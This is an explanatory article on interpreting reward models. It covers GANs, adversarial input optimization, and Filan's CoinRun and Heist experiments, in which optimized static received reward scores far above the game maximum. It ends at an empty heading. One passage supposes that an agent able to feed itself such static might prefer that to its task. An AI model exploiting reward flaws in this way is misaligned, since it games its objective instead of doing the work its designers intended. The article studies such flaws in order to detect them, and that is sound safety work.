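# Using a GAN to generate inputs for interpreting a reward model

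## Reward models, and why interpreting one needs inputs

A reward model is a network trained to give a numerical score to a state, a transition, an image or a text, as a proxy for what people want. It is mainly used in reinforcement learning, where an agent tries actions and gradually changes its policy, the rule it uses to choose them, to collect more reward. Interpreting a reward model means finding out what in the input raises or lowers the score, and whether that matches what the designers intended. In practice, this involves choosing inputs and running them through the network. One way to get these inputs is to train a generative adversarial network (GAN) on realistic examples, then sample or search its output for cases that the reward model scores in revealing ways.

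### What a reward model computes

In a game or a robot simulation, the reward model usually scores a transition, which is one step in the environment: an observation $s$, an action $a$, and the next observation $s'$. The model is a function $R(s, a, s')$ that returns a single number. For text, the input is typically a prompt and a response. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for interpreting such models, says they usually have a single numerical output in place of the layer that a language model uses to score every word in its vocabulary. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also survey rewards for images and video, some of which measure how closely footage of the agent matches a written description of the task.

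For simple tasks, engineers write the reward by hand. A standard simulated walking robot earns points for surviving and moving forward, and loses points for motor effort. Nobody knows how to write such a formula for considerate driving or a helpful answer, so the reward has to come from human data. One kind of human data is demonstrations, which inverse reinforcement learning uses to find a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour would be optimal or nearly optimal. Many reward functions meet this condition for any given set of demonstrations, so the methods add an assumption. A common one is that the probability of a demonstration grows exponentially with its total reward, which makes bad behaviour rare.

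Comparisons are often cheaper to collect. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people state which of two short stretches of behaviour they prefer. The usual link between such choices and the reward is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(1 \text{ preferred to } 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

Here $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total rewards of the two stretches. If one stretch's total is one point higher, the model predicts that people will pick it about 73% of the time, and if it is two points higher, about 88%. Training adjusts the network until these predictions fit the recorded choices. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes the full cycle, in which the current policy acts, a labeller compares pairs of stretches from what it did, the network fits the comparisons, and the policy trains on the new reward. The reward model therefore learns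 from whatever each successive policy happened to do.

### The case for inspecting the reward itself

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, and Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, argue that training a policy on a reward model and watching the result is not enough to test the model. If a driving agent performs badly, the reward model may be scoring the wrong things, or the training algorithm may have failed to find a policy that earns a high score, and the bad driving looks the same in both cases. Training also takes a lot of compute, which makes it slow to compare several candidate rewards. A major reason to learn a reward instead of copying behaviour directly is to reuse it in environments that work differently. A good policy in one environment is little evidence that the reward will work in the others,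 and training a policy in all of them is usually infeasible.

Michaud and colleagues illustrate the danger with a car whose dashboard indicator lights up whenever the human driver brakes. A reward model that learns from such drives could come to reward braking when the indicator is on, although the indicator has nothing to do with why the driver braked. Its scores on ordinary drives would look right, but a policy trained on it would probably be unsafe.

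They also expect rewards to be easier to understand than policies, because a goal is simpler than the route to it. They borrow an example from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a passenger whose friend drives him to the airport through a strange city can't predict the turns but can predict where the trip will end. Policies may grow very complicated as agents become more capable, while human aims stay about as complicated as they are now, so on this view looking at the reward should become more useful over time. This is a conjecture, and I think it is a weaker reason than the problem of assigning blame. A network can be complicated even when the aim is simple, and Jenner and Gleave found some learned rewards hard to read even after simplifying them.

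A researcher who knows the correct reward can skip interpretation and measure the distance between the learned reward and the correct one. This works for benchmarking, but people resort to reward learning because they cannot write the correct reward down.

There is a real objection to all this, which is that behaviour is what matters in the end, and very different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. The standard example is reward shaping, which adds a term to the reward that changes the scores of single transitions but not which policies are optimal:

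$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

$\Phi$ is any function that assigns a number to each state, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, is the factor by which the agent discounts later rewards. Over an episode the added terms cancel, apart from a contribution from the starting state, which the policy cannot affect. Someone who inspects $R'$ transition by transition may therefore find many odd scores that do no harm. Michaud and colleagues similarly found that some learned rewards computed the wrong thing and still trained reasonable policies. They accept that interpreting policies remains necessary, since failures of optimization show up only in the policy. They also warn that their methods can expose faults in a reward but cannot guarantee that there are none. Still, inspection may catch a bad reward before anyone trains or deploys an agent on it.

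Interpreting reward models is a young field. Michaud and colleagues knew of no earlier work that applied neural-network interpretability methods directly to reward functions, and Yu and colleagues still listed the interpretation of reward models as a future direction in 2025. Work on text reward models has since picked up. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) study a model through the tokens (words or pieces of words) it scores highest and lowest. *SAFER* (2025), on safety in text reward models, criticizes most existing methods for justifying a score at a high level without explaining the network's internal workings.

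### Where the inputs come from

The weights of a large network are millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can work out its preferences by reading them. Most interpretability methods examine what happens when an input passes through the network. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, divides the methods for image networks into two families. One family, attribution, explains the network's response to a given input. The best-known attribution method is the saliency map, which marks the parts of the input that matter most to the output. In its simplest form, it is the derivative of the reward with respect to each pixel. A related method blurs one patch of the image at a time and records how much the reward changes. Both methods need a transition to use as input.

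Feature visualization creates its own input, optimizing it to strongly activate a chosen part of a network, here the reward output. The procedure starts from random noise, computes how each pixel would have to change to raise the score, changes all of them slightly, and repeats. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) already described both techniques for image classifiers.

Some newer methods look further inside the reward model, but they still require choosing input texts. *reward-lens* organizes its analysis around the weight vector of the final layer, which is the direction in the network's internal space that determines the score. This vector is available without any input, but the activations along it exist only once a text has gone through the model, and the library's tests used about 695 pairs of responses per model. *SAFER* applies a method that splits a network's activations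 into many separate features, so it also needs texts to produce those activations.

There are three main sources of inputs. The first is recorded data, such as frames from actual play. Recorded inputs are realistic, and a large collection covers the whole range of scores, including middling ones. But they also preserve every coincidence in the data. If braking and the dashboard light always occur together, recordings can't show which one the reward model relies on. Researchers can edit inputs by hand to separate such pairs, as Michaud and colleagues did, but this is slow and requires a hypothesis to test.

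Direct optimization, the second source of inputs, isn't tied to the data in this way, so it can separate what causes a high score from what merely accompanies it. Without further constraints, though, it tends to produce images full of noise.

The third source, a generator, lies between the other two. It is a network that learns from recorded data what realistic inputs look like and then makes new ones. *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) used a generator to study game-playing agents (not reward models), after optimization from noise proved too unconstrained and often produced images that fooled the network. The drawback, as *Feature Visualization* points out, is that one may no longer be able to tell which parts of an image come from the network under study and which from the generator.

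### How a GAN works

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie et al., 2014) introduced the GAN, a pair of networks that train against each other. The generator, $G$, takes a latent vector $z$, a list of random numbers drawn from a simple distribution such as a bell curve, and turns it into an input $G(z)$, such as a game frame. The discriminator, $D$, takes a frame and outputs the probability that it came from the training data rather than the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police, who force each other to improve until the fake notes are indistinguishable from real ones.

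The two networks share one objective:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. The first term averages over real frames $x$ from the data distribution $p_{\text{data}}$, and it is high when the discriminator gives real frames a probability near 1. The second term averages over latent vectors $z$ from their distribution $p_z$, and it is high when the discriminator gives generated frames a probability near 0. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the sum of the two terms ("max over $D$") and adjusts the generator to lower it ("min over $G$"). The generator affects only the second term. If the discriminator gives a generated frame a probability of 0.1, the frame contributes log 0.9, about −0.11. If the generator improves and the probability rises to 0.9, the contribution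 falls to log 0.1, about −2.3.

Each round of training draws a batch of real frames and a batch of latent vectors, takes one or more small steps to improve the discriminator, and then takes one to improve the generator. Early in training, the generator's frames are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty. The second term is then almost flat, so the generator gets hardly any signal about how to improve. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore train the generator to maximize $\log D(G(z))$, which serves the same goal but has a much steeper slope at the start.

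In theory, the game has a single best outcome, in which the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly and the discriminator outputs ½ for every input. The proof assumes that the networks have unlimited capacity and that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step. Actual training adjusts the parameters of finite networks, and *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the classical conditions for convergence do not hold in that setting. Also, a GAN can generate a frame but does not give the probability of that frame.

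Other generative models can also produce the inputs. A variational autoencoder consists of an encoder and a decoder that are trained together. The encoder maps each input to a region of latent space, and the decoder maps points in that space back to inputs. A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps.

GANs can also be used to learn the reward itself. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016) proved in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* that one method of inverse reinforcement learning is equivalent to a GAN in which the generator is the policy and the discriminator contains the learned cost, which is the reward with its sign reversed. When a GAN instead supplies inputs for interpretation, the reward model already exists and stays fixed. The generator learns from game frames alone, and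 the discriminator scores how realistic a frame is, not how good the play is.

### The data manifold

Atari experiments often shrink each game frame to 84 by 84 grey pixels. With 256 shades per pixel, the number of possible images has about 17,000 digits. Setting every pixel at random produces static, and someone could do this for a lifetime without seeing anything like a frame of Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. A real frame depends on a few facts: where the paddle and ball are, which bricks remain, and what the score is. Moving the ball a little produces another real frame.

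The data manifold is the small region of all possible inputs in which realistic inputs lie. One can think of it as a crumpled sheet of paper in a very large room. The sheet has a surface to move around on, but it takes up almost none of the room. Inputs elsewhere in the room are off-manifold, and they include real frames with a little static added as well as pure static. (The word "manifold" comes from mathematics, where it means a smooth surface; a game whose bricks vanish one at a time fits that only loosely.)

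A generator restricts the search to the surface formed by its possible outputs. Goodfellow (2017) points out in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* that a generator can cover the whole input space only if $z$ has at least as many dimensions as the input. With 100 numbers in $z$ and 7,056 pixels in the frame, the generator can produce almost none of the possible frames. How closely its surface follows the one on which real frames lie depends on how well its training went.

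The reward model learned its scores from recorded behaviour, so its training data contained only realistic images. Human judgement didn't constrain its scores for unrealistic images, and an optimizer that can change every pixel separately can produce such images.

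## Optimizing the input directly, and why the result looks like noise

Direct optimization holds the reward model fixed and searches for the input that it scores highest:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x R(x)$$

For a game transition, $x$ is the list of all pixel values in the two frames, and the search can run separately for each action. Each small change to the pixels follows the gradient $\nabla_x R(x)$, which collects the derivatives of the reward with respect to every pixel value, hence the name gradient ascent:

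$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\nabla_x R(x_t)$$

The number $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Training a network uses the same arithmetic but adjusts the weights and keeps the inputs fixed.

The search has no natural stopping point because a reward model's output is usually a weighted sum with no upper limit. It can exceed 10 even when 10 is the highest reward in the game, whereas a classifier's probability for a class cannot exceed 1.

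### Attempts to keep the image smooth

*Feature Visualization* reports that tuning the step size does not remove the noise for an image classifier. Researchers therefore steer the optimization towards smoother images, for example by penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels or blurring the image at every step. Both methods also remove legitimate detail such as sharp edges.

Another option is to have the optimizer adjust an image's Fourier components instead of its pixels. These components are the strengths of the waves, of different widths and directions, that add up to the image. Adjusting them changes many pixels together at each step, and with suitable scaling, fine texture builds up more slowly. The set of possible images and the highest-scoring image stay the same, but the optimizer takes a different path, so a search of limited length ends at a different image.

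Random translations change the objective. Before each step, the program shifts the image a few pixels in a random direction, so the search in effect maximizes the average reward over many shifted copies. A pattern that scores highly only when it lines up exactly with certain pixels has a low average. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applied the method to game-playing agents. It started from four frames of random noise and for most images used random shifts as the only regularizer (a method for keeping an optimized image reasonable). A generator trained on real frames constrains the image much more tightly than any of these regularizers.

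### A linear example

Suppose the reward were a weighted sum of the pixel values, $R(x) = w \cdot x$, and every weight were either 0.01 or −0.01, with some of each. A transition made of two colour frames of 64 by 64 pixels contains 2 × 64 × 64 × 3 = 24,576 values, which here run from 0 to 1. If we raise each value in a real transition that has a positive weight by 0.02, and lower each value that has a negative weight by the same amount, every change adds 0.0002 to the reward, and together they add about 4.9. On the usual scale of 256 shades, 0.02 is about five shades, which is hardly visible. If the only reward in the game is 10 points for reaching a goal, these changes add about half that much.

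The direction of the changes is what matters. If a coin flip decided whether each value went up or down, the gains and losses would mostly cancel, and the reward would typically move by about 0.03. The favourable direction is more than 150 times as effective as a random one of the same size. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, give the general rule. If no value changes by more than $\epsilon$, the weights have average size $m$, and there are $n$ values, the output can grow by

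$$\epsilon \, m \, n$$

The total change grows with $n$ even though the limit on each change does not, so an optimizer can alter the model's output more with a large image than with a small one.

With no limit on the size of the changes, an optimizer starting from uniform grey pushes every value to 0 or 1 according to the sign of its weight, and gains about 123. The resulting image shows only the signs of the weights, so it looks like coloured static if those signs vary irregularly from one pixel to the next. Only a few combinations of pixel changes turn one real frame into another, and the combination that the optimizer favours is almost never one of them.

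One reason the weights can be so irregular is that neighbouring pixels in real frames usually have nearly the same colour. If two neighbours are exactly equal in every training frame, only the sum of their weights affects the reward, so weights of 0.06 and −0.04 give the same reward on those frames as weights of 0.01 and 0.01. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so any difference between their random starting values remains after training. An optimizer that can set the two pixels separately will brighten one and darken the other, and doing this across thousands of such pairs produces static.

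In this linear model, random translations would greatly reduce the gain from static. Shifts of up to 8 pixels in each direction average each weight with its neighbours over a 17-by-17 block. If the signs are random, the averages are about 17 times smaller than the original weights, and the gain shrinks accordingly.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on classifiers. They trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it got 1.6% of them wrong. When they shifted every pixel by 0.25 in whichever direction made the model do worse, it got 99% wrong, although the added pattern looked nothing like the difference between a 3 and a 7. They also fed pure noise to digit classifiers. One deep network gave some digit a probability above one half on 98% of the noise images, with an average confidence of about 93%. The output of a linear unit keeps growing as the input moves away from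 the data. A network whose units respond only near particular points made none of these mistakes on noise, but networks of that type generalize poorly.

Real reward models are not linear, so the example is not a literal account of them. Many modern networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they divide the input space into a huge number of small regions and are linear within each one. If the linear explanation held exactly, an image and its slightly altered version would lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this on an image classifier and found that the path between the two images crossed many regions, more than a path in a random direction did. Small changes can still add up in a deep network, but their combined effect need not follow the simple formula.

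### The CoinRun and Heist reward models

In the doctoral dissertation *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) tried direct optimization on reward models for two video games, searching over pixels and Fourier components. Both games come from Procgen, a set of 16 games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* to test how well agents generalize. A program generates each level, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a few layouts. In CoinRun, the agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin at the end, and dies if it touches an enemy or lava. The transition in which it reaches the coin has a reward of 10, and all others have 0. In Heist, the agent collects keys and opens locks to reach a diamond, which also gives a reward of 10.

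The main CoinRun network was trained on 900,173 transitions from a trained agent's play and tested on another 100,019. Only 0.93% of the transitions had a reward. Always guessing the average would give a mean squared error of 0.92. After 15 epochs (passes through the data), the network's test error was 0.046, about the same as a model that missed one coin in twenty and got everything else right. A second network trained for 40 epochs and reached 0.038. For Heist, Filan discarded about 95% of the unrewarded transitions, which left about 119,000 for training. The network's test error was 0.012, compared with 0.4 for guessing the average.

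These networks learned from the game's true reward, so the data contained no human labelling mistakes or ambiguous preferences. They were also good models by the usual measure, test error. The study is therefore a fairly favourable case for reward learning, although the networks were small and the games simple.

The first search started from random Fourier components and ran for 512 steps, with random shifts of up to 8 pixels. Filan made one input for each of the 15 actions. The predicted rewards for these inputs ranged from 200 to 1,200 and averaged 700, in a game where the true maximum is 10. A typical result had sharp-edged shapes against a blurrier background. The shapes were in the same place in both frames but changed from pink in the first to cyan in the second. There was no recognizable agent and no coin.

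The second search started from real transitions in which the agent reached the coin, and changed the pixels directly. The network scored such transitions at about 10 to begin with. In one example, the score rose as follows:

| Steps | Predicted reward | Appearance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50 | Fuzziness around the agent and the coin |
| 16 | 96 | The fuzzy area is larger and has changed colour |
| 32 | 158 | Larger still, and no longer round |
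| 64 | 229 | Larger and more brightly coloured |
| 128 | 1,401 | Random-looking pixels over almost all of both frames |

At 8 steps a viewer could still make out the scene. By 128 steps only a faint version of the same colour change, from pink and yellow to cyan, remained. The score also jumped sixfold between steps 64 and 128, whereas it climbed steadily in the linear example.

### Why the scores could get so high

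The network's architecture, as Filan describes it, may partly explain why the result looks like noise. The network has five layers of 3-by-3 filters that move one pixel at a time, so each position in the last of these layers depends only on an 11-by-11 patch of the two frames. The network then averages over all 4,096 positions and computes the reward from the averages. Apart from a constant, the reward is therefore the average of 4,096 scores, one for each patch.

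When the agent touches a coin, only the patches near the contact differ from those of an ordinary frame. If these are the 121 patches that contain one particular pixel, they have to score about 340 each to bring the average up to 10. An image that repeated the same local pattern everywhere would then get a reward of about 340, without any patch scoring higher than patches do in real frames. This fits how the fuzzy area spread outward from the agent and the coin as the score rose. However, this explanation is an inference from the architecture, not one of Filan's results, and it doesn't account for scores above 1,000. To reach those, the patches must also have become stranger than anything in the data.

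Because of the averaging, the random translations also had almost no effect as a regularizer, though they would work well against the linear model. Shifting a pattern by 8 pixels moves its patches but hardly changes their average, except near the edges of the frame.

*Feature Visualization* attributes an important part of the noise to strided convolutions and pooling, which skip or merge pixels and so leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. Filan's networks used neither between their layers, yet direct search over pixels still filled the frames with random-looking colour. Those operations may make the noise worse, but they can't be the whole cause.

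### What the controls ruled out

The colour change from pink to cyan appeared in both kinds of search, but it does not produce a high predicted reward on its own. When Filan tested a plain pink frame followed by a plain cyan one, the predicted reward was not high.

Filan scrambled the pixels of the optimized images to test whether the network responded only to the mix of colours and not to their arrangement. Scrambling keeps every colour but destroys every shape. The scores fell from the hundreds to between 2 and 18, so arrangement accounts for most of the score. The remainder is not negligible, because the scrambled images often scored as much as a real coin.

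CoinRun's camera always keeps the agent in the middle of the image, so the spreading fuzziness could have meant that the network was responding to the middle of the image rather than to the agent and the coin. Filan edited a transition so that both objects stood off to one side, and ran the search again. The score went from 9.8 to 1,217 in 128 steps, and the fuzzy area grew around the agent and the coin in their new place, so the two objects matter to the network even when they are away from the middle.

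Because the optimized images looked random, Filan also tried unoptimized noise. Each pixel value came from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and variance 1, clipped to lie between 0 and 1. About 62% of the values are therefore exactly 0 or 1, which makes the images look like high-contrast static. The two frames were different noise images in one version and identical in the other. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the predicted reward, along with the scores for Filan's hand-edited CoinRun frames.

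| Input | CoinRun, 15 epochs | CoinRun, 40 epochs | Heist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, two different frames | 7.3 ± 6.3 | 40.1 ± 15.5 | 85.2 ± 25.2 |
| Noise, the same frame twice | 9.9 ± 6.2 | 70.5 ± 19.4 | 3.0 ± 3.7 |
| Real frames, agent reaches coin | 9.7 ± 1.3 | 9.7 ± 0.6 | – |
| Agent and coin moved left | 6.0 ± 3.3 | 7.6 ± 2.6 | – |
| Coin placed above the agent | 0.15 ± 0.51 | 0.3 ± 1.1 | – |

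The correct reward for noise is 0, since no agent reaches anything. In CoinRun, repeating the same noise scored even higher than changing it, so the abrupt change between frames did not cause those networks' high scores. In Heist, however, most of the score depended on the change. Of the two CoinRun networks, the one trained longer, for 40 epochs, had the lower test error but scored noise several times higher. Two networks are too few to establish a trend, especially since Filan found that training runs varied a lot, but they do show that a lower test error does not guarantee lower scores on noise.

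The patch calculation above helps explain these numbers. Noise fills all 4,096 patches with unfamiliar patterns, so the 15-epoch network can give it a reward of 7 even when the average patch scores only about 2% as much as a patch in which the agent touches the coin.

### Realistic frames that score too low

The hand-edited frames test for the opposite kind of error. Filan took 16 real transitions in which the agent reached the coin and rearranged them in an image editor. The agent still clearly reaches the coin in the edited frames, so the correct reward is 10. The 15-epoch network's average score fell from 9.7 to 6.0 when Filan moved the agent and the coin left together, and to 0.15 when he instead showed the agent jumping up to a coin above it.

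Filan concludes that the networks cannot be representing the distance between the agent and the coin and using it properly, since that would be enough to get these frames right. They may instead rely on the usual side-by-side arrangement of the two objects, the coin's position near the ground, or the agent's usual height in the frame. The edit changes all of these at once, so it does not show which. Filan had earlier tried other edits on a smaller network that saw only one frame, including removing the coin, replacing it with an enemy, and painting the background in the coin's colours. Most of these failed to fool that network, so it was not simply detecting yellow pixels.

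Maximizing the reward would never have found the jumping frames, because the reward model's error is to score them too low. Filan found them by forming a hypothesis and editing images to test it, although the spreading fuzziness around the agent and the coin had suggested where to look.

Filan then trained linear probes, which are linear functions that predict a chosen quantity from a layer of the network. If the network represents the distance from agent to coin in a straightforward way, a probe should recover it. In the 15-epoch network, the best probe had an error of 11.4, compared with 17.2 for always guessing the average distance. At the last hidden layer, the probe did no better than guessing the average. On frames where the coin was close to the agent, the best probe roughly halved the error. The networks therefore contain some information about distance, but not much. The small patches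 may be part of the reason, since a network that processes only 11 pixels at a time cannot directly measure a longer distance.

### Training against the optimized inputs

If optimization finds inputs that score too high, one can add them to the training data with a reward of 0. Filan tried this and had difficulty getting it to work, possibly because the network's errors on such inputs are so large that they outweigh everything else it learns from. One run succeeded. In each epoch from the fifth to the tenth, Filan optimized the highest-scoring real transitions for 16 steps and added the results to the data, equal in number to 0.1% of the training set.

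Afterwards the network almost always scored noise at about 0. Searches from random Fourier components also ended at about 0, but probably because the units in the last hidden layer had all switched off and left no gradient to follow, so these searches don't show whether high-scoring inputs existed. Such inputs did still exist, since sixteen steps from real frames now led to a predicted reward of about 21, compared with about 100 for the ordinary 15-epoch network.

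The network still failed on the hand-edited frames. Its average output was 8.9 for the original frames, 4.6 for the frames shifted left, and 0.03 for the frames with the coin above the agent. Its probes for distance were no better. Filan points out that the run ended with a test error of 0.109, more than twice that of the 15-epoch network, so part of the weakness may come from incomplete training.

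The labels are also a problem. The method assumes that no optimized input shows the agent reaching the coin, but the network already scored the starting frames highly. Some inputs from the end of the run showed yellow pixels where the coin had been and a pale smudge that looked like a smeared agent. A label of 0 is debatable for these inputs, and training on it could teach the network something false about coins.

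Goodfellow and colleagues had seen a similar limit in classifiers. They trained a digit classifier to make no errors on plain noise, but noise that had gone through a single optimization step still fooled it. More thorough training against altered images can give better results. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), direct optimization produced unsatisfying images for ordinary classifiers but easily recognizable features for classifiers trained to resist small malicious changes. The smeared agent in Filan's run may be a weak version of the same effect, though one run isn't enough to tell.

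### How much the visualizations revealed

Filan concludes from the optimized images that the network does not rely on an extremely simple pixel-level cue, that it scores transitions higher when the same shapes stay in place between frames, and that the region around the agent and the coin matters. The images also prompted the test with random noise, which exposed a serious fault. But Filan says that much of what the networks compute remained unexplained, and that the clearest lesson was that they give some inputs far too much reward. An agent that could feed itself static might prefer that to doing its task, though people disagree about whether inputs like these count as real defects.

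He also concludes more broadly that the usual assumption behind these tools, that networks represent understandable features as directions in their activations, may be wrong. The failed visualizations are poor evidence for this. *Understanding RL Vision*, an earlier Distill article about a CoinRun agent, also got nothing useful from gradient ascent, which produced only "featureless clouds of color" beyond the first layer. Varying the random shifts, penalizing extreme colours, retraining the agent on more varied graphics and briefly trying adversarial training did not noticeably improve the images.

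Yet the same network contained understandable features. When the researchers looked at patches of real frames that strongly activated parts of a middle layer, they found detectors for coins, buzzsaws, enemies and the edges of platforms. They then edited the weights to blind the agent to buzzsaws. The share of levels in which a buzzsaw killed it rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its other failures hardly changed. So optimizing the input can produce meaningless images even when the network has understandable features. This network chose actions and predicted success, but it was not a reward model, and Filan's networks may really have lacked such features. The hand-edited frames and the probes are better evidence for that than the noise.

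According to *Understanding RL Vision*, an agent can tell the objects in CoinRun apart using a few small configurations of pixels. A network that relies on these shortcuts does well on the narrow range of images that the game produces, but the shortcuts behave unpredictably in the full space of images, where the optimizer works. This explanation attributes the noise as much to the narrow range of training images as to the search. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, likewise found that ordinary image networks process optimized images very differently from natural ones.

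Filan's study covered a few small networks, and it seems no one had replicated it by late 2026. Work on larger reward models, done for other purposes, has found related problems. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) examined a method that adjusts an image generator's random input noise so that the image scores higher on a reward model trained on human preferences. Over 30 steps, the reward rose while unnatural fine-grained patterns spread through the image, despite a term meant to prevent this. *CoRe* (2026) compared real videos with those from a video generator trained against a fixed reward model. Inside the reward model, the two kinds were almost perfectly separate. The generated videos lay beyond the high-scoring end of the real ones, where the reward model had no training labels and gave uniformly high rewards.

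## Searching through a generator for realistic inputs

Direct optimization filled the CoinRun frames with static because the optimizer could set every pixel separately. Latent search instead changes only the latent vector $z$, which the generator $G$ turns into a transition, so the reward model $R$ scores only inputs that the generator can produce.

### The procedure

1. Run one or more policies in the environment and record transitions. The generator has no other data, so the choice of policies limits what it can learn to draw.
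2. Train the generator on those transitions. The reward model plays no part in this step.
3. Freeze both networks, so that neither set of weights changes again.
4. Either draw many latent vectors at random and sort the resulting transitions by $R(G(z))$, or start from one latent vector and optimize it.
5. Look at the transitions that come out, form a hypothesis about the reward model, and test it on other inputs.

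In the second version of step 4, the search solves

$$z^* = \arg\max_z \; R(G(z)) - \lambda \lVert z \rVert^2$$

The penalty keeps $z$ from growing much longer than the vectors the generator received in training, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. One can look for low rewards by replacing $R$ with $-R$, or for rewards near a chosen value $c$ by replacing $R$ with $-(R-c)^2$.

The search needs the derivative of the reward with respect to $z$, which comes from the chain rule:

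$$\nabla_z R(G(z)) = J_G(z)^\top \, \nabla_x R(x), \qquad x = G(z)$$

$J_G(z)$ is the Jacobian, a table of how much each pixel value changes with each component of $z$. For two CoinRun frames and a latent vector of 100 numbers, it has 24,576 rows and 100 columns, though in practice a program computes the product without building the table. If one component of $z$ moves the agent to the right, its entry in the gradient adds up the effects of all the pixel changes that this movement causes. A pattern of static may raise the reward much more, but the search cannot move in that direction if no component of $z$ produces static.

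Sampling inputs and sorting them by reward is simpler than optimization and often enough. About 0.93% of the transitions in Filan's CoinRun data had a reward, so if a generator reproduced that share, 1,000 random samples would include about nine rewarded transitions, and the rest would show how the reward model scores ordinary ones. A mistake that affects one transition in a million would take about a million samples to find. Optimization might find it in a few hundred steps if the reward's gradient leads towards it. In CoinRun the correct reward is 0 almost everywhere, so the gradient may not give a useful direction to a search that starts from an ordinary transition. Starting from the best of a few thousand samples partly avoids this problem.

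### Generating both frames and the action together

A policy takes only the current observation as input, and so does a value function, which estimates how much reward an agent will collect from a state onward. A generator of observations is therefore enough to study either one. Generating inputs for a reward model on transitions is harder, because each input consists of an observation, an action and the next observation, which must be consistent with each other.

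If a generator made single frames, two independent draws would almost always show different CoinRun levels. Both frames might be realistic, but no action leads from one to the other. Suppose the reward model includes a shaping term $\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ measures progress through the level from 0 to 1 and $\gamma$ is close to 1. A real step might change $\Phi$ by 0.01. An optimizer searching over two unrelated frames would exploit the shaping term by pairing a frame from the start of a level with one from the end. The term would then be nearly 1, about a hundred times its value for a real step.

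Filan's networks take both frames as input and have one output for each action. For each recorded transition, training adjusted only the output for the action the agent took. If the generated frames show the agent moving right and the search maximizes the output for "down and left", the result depends on a combination that had no label in training. The generator should therefore produce the action together with the frames, or take it as an extra input, $G(z, a)$. The second option suits games better, because an action such as "jump" cannot change gradually. The researcher then runs one search per action.

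In a GAN, the discriminator should also receive all three parts: both frames and the action. It can then reject a pair of frames that each look realistic but show the agent jumping when the action was to stand still.

### Why a normal length does not make a latent vector typical

Suppose $z$ has 100 components, each drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The square of each component averages 1, so the squared length of $z$ is about 100 and its length is about 10. Nearly all draws have a length between 8 and 12. The generator is trained almost entirely on vectors of about this length, so an obvious safeguard is to hold the length at 10 during the search.

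Suppose the reward is linear in $z$, so that $R(G(z)) = u \cdot z$ for some direction $u$ of length 1. Random draws then have a mean reward of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best vector of length 10 is $10u$, whose reward of 10 is ten standard deviations above the mean. A random draw would reach that about once in $10^{23}$ attempts. The vector's length is typical, but random draws almost never align so closely with $u$. The generator almost certainly never received anything like it in training, so its output may not be realistic. Even if it is, it shows an event that practically never happens.

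Other ways of choosing $z$ give very different results in the same example:

| How $z$ is chosen | Reward | Length of $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| One random draw | 0 on average | About 10 |
| Best of 1,000 draws | About 3.2 | About 10.5 |
| Best of 1,000,000 draws | About 4.9 | About 11 |
| Maximizing $u \cdot z - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z \rVert^2$ | 1 | 1 |
| Best vector of length 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Random draw plus $3u$ | 3 on average | About 10.4 |

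Subtracting the penalty $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z \rVert^2$ makes the result atypical in the opposite way, even though it is the same as adding the logarithm of the normal density, up to a constant. The reward is modest, but the other 99 components are all exactly 0, which no random draw comes near. If those components control the scenery, the enemies and the platforms, the search returns a strangely average level.

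Limiting each latent component separately can be even looser than fixing the length. If all 100 components of $u$ are equal, each is 0.1, and a search that can set every latent component to 3 reaches a reward of 30.

The last row of the table works better because it keeps the randomness in the other directions. It is a special case of sampling $z$ with probability proportional to

$$p(z)\, e^{\beta R(G(z))}$$

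where $p$ is the original distribution and $\beta$ sets how strongly the sampling favours high rewards. For the linear reward, this gives an ordinary random draw shifted by $\beta u$. For a real reward model there is no such shortcut, but a random walk that combines gradient steps with the right amount of noise approximates it. The results are varied examples of high-reward transitions, where pure maximization gives a single extreme.

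Real reward models are not linear in $z$, so these numbers only illustrate the problem. A researcher can compare the reward of an optimized transition with the rewards of several thousand random samples from the same generator. If the optimized transition's reward is far higher than all of theirs, the length of $z$ does not show that the transition is realistic.

### How far anyone has tested this on reward models

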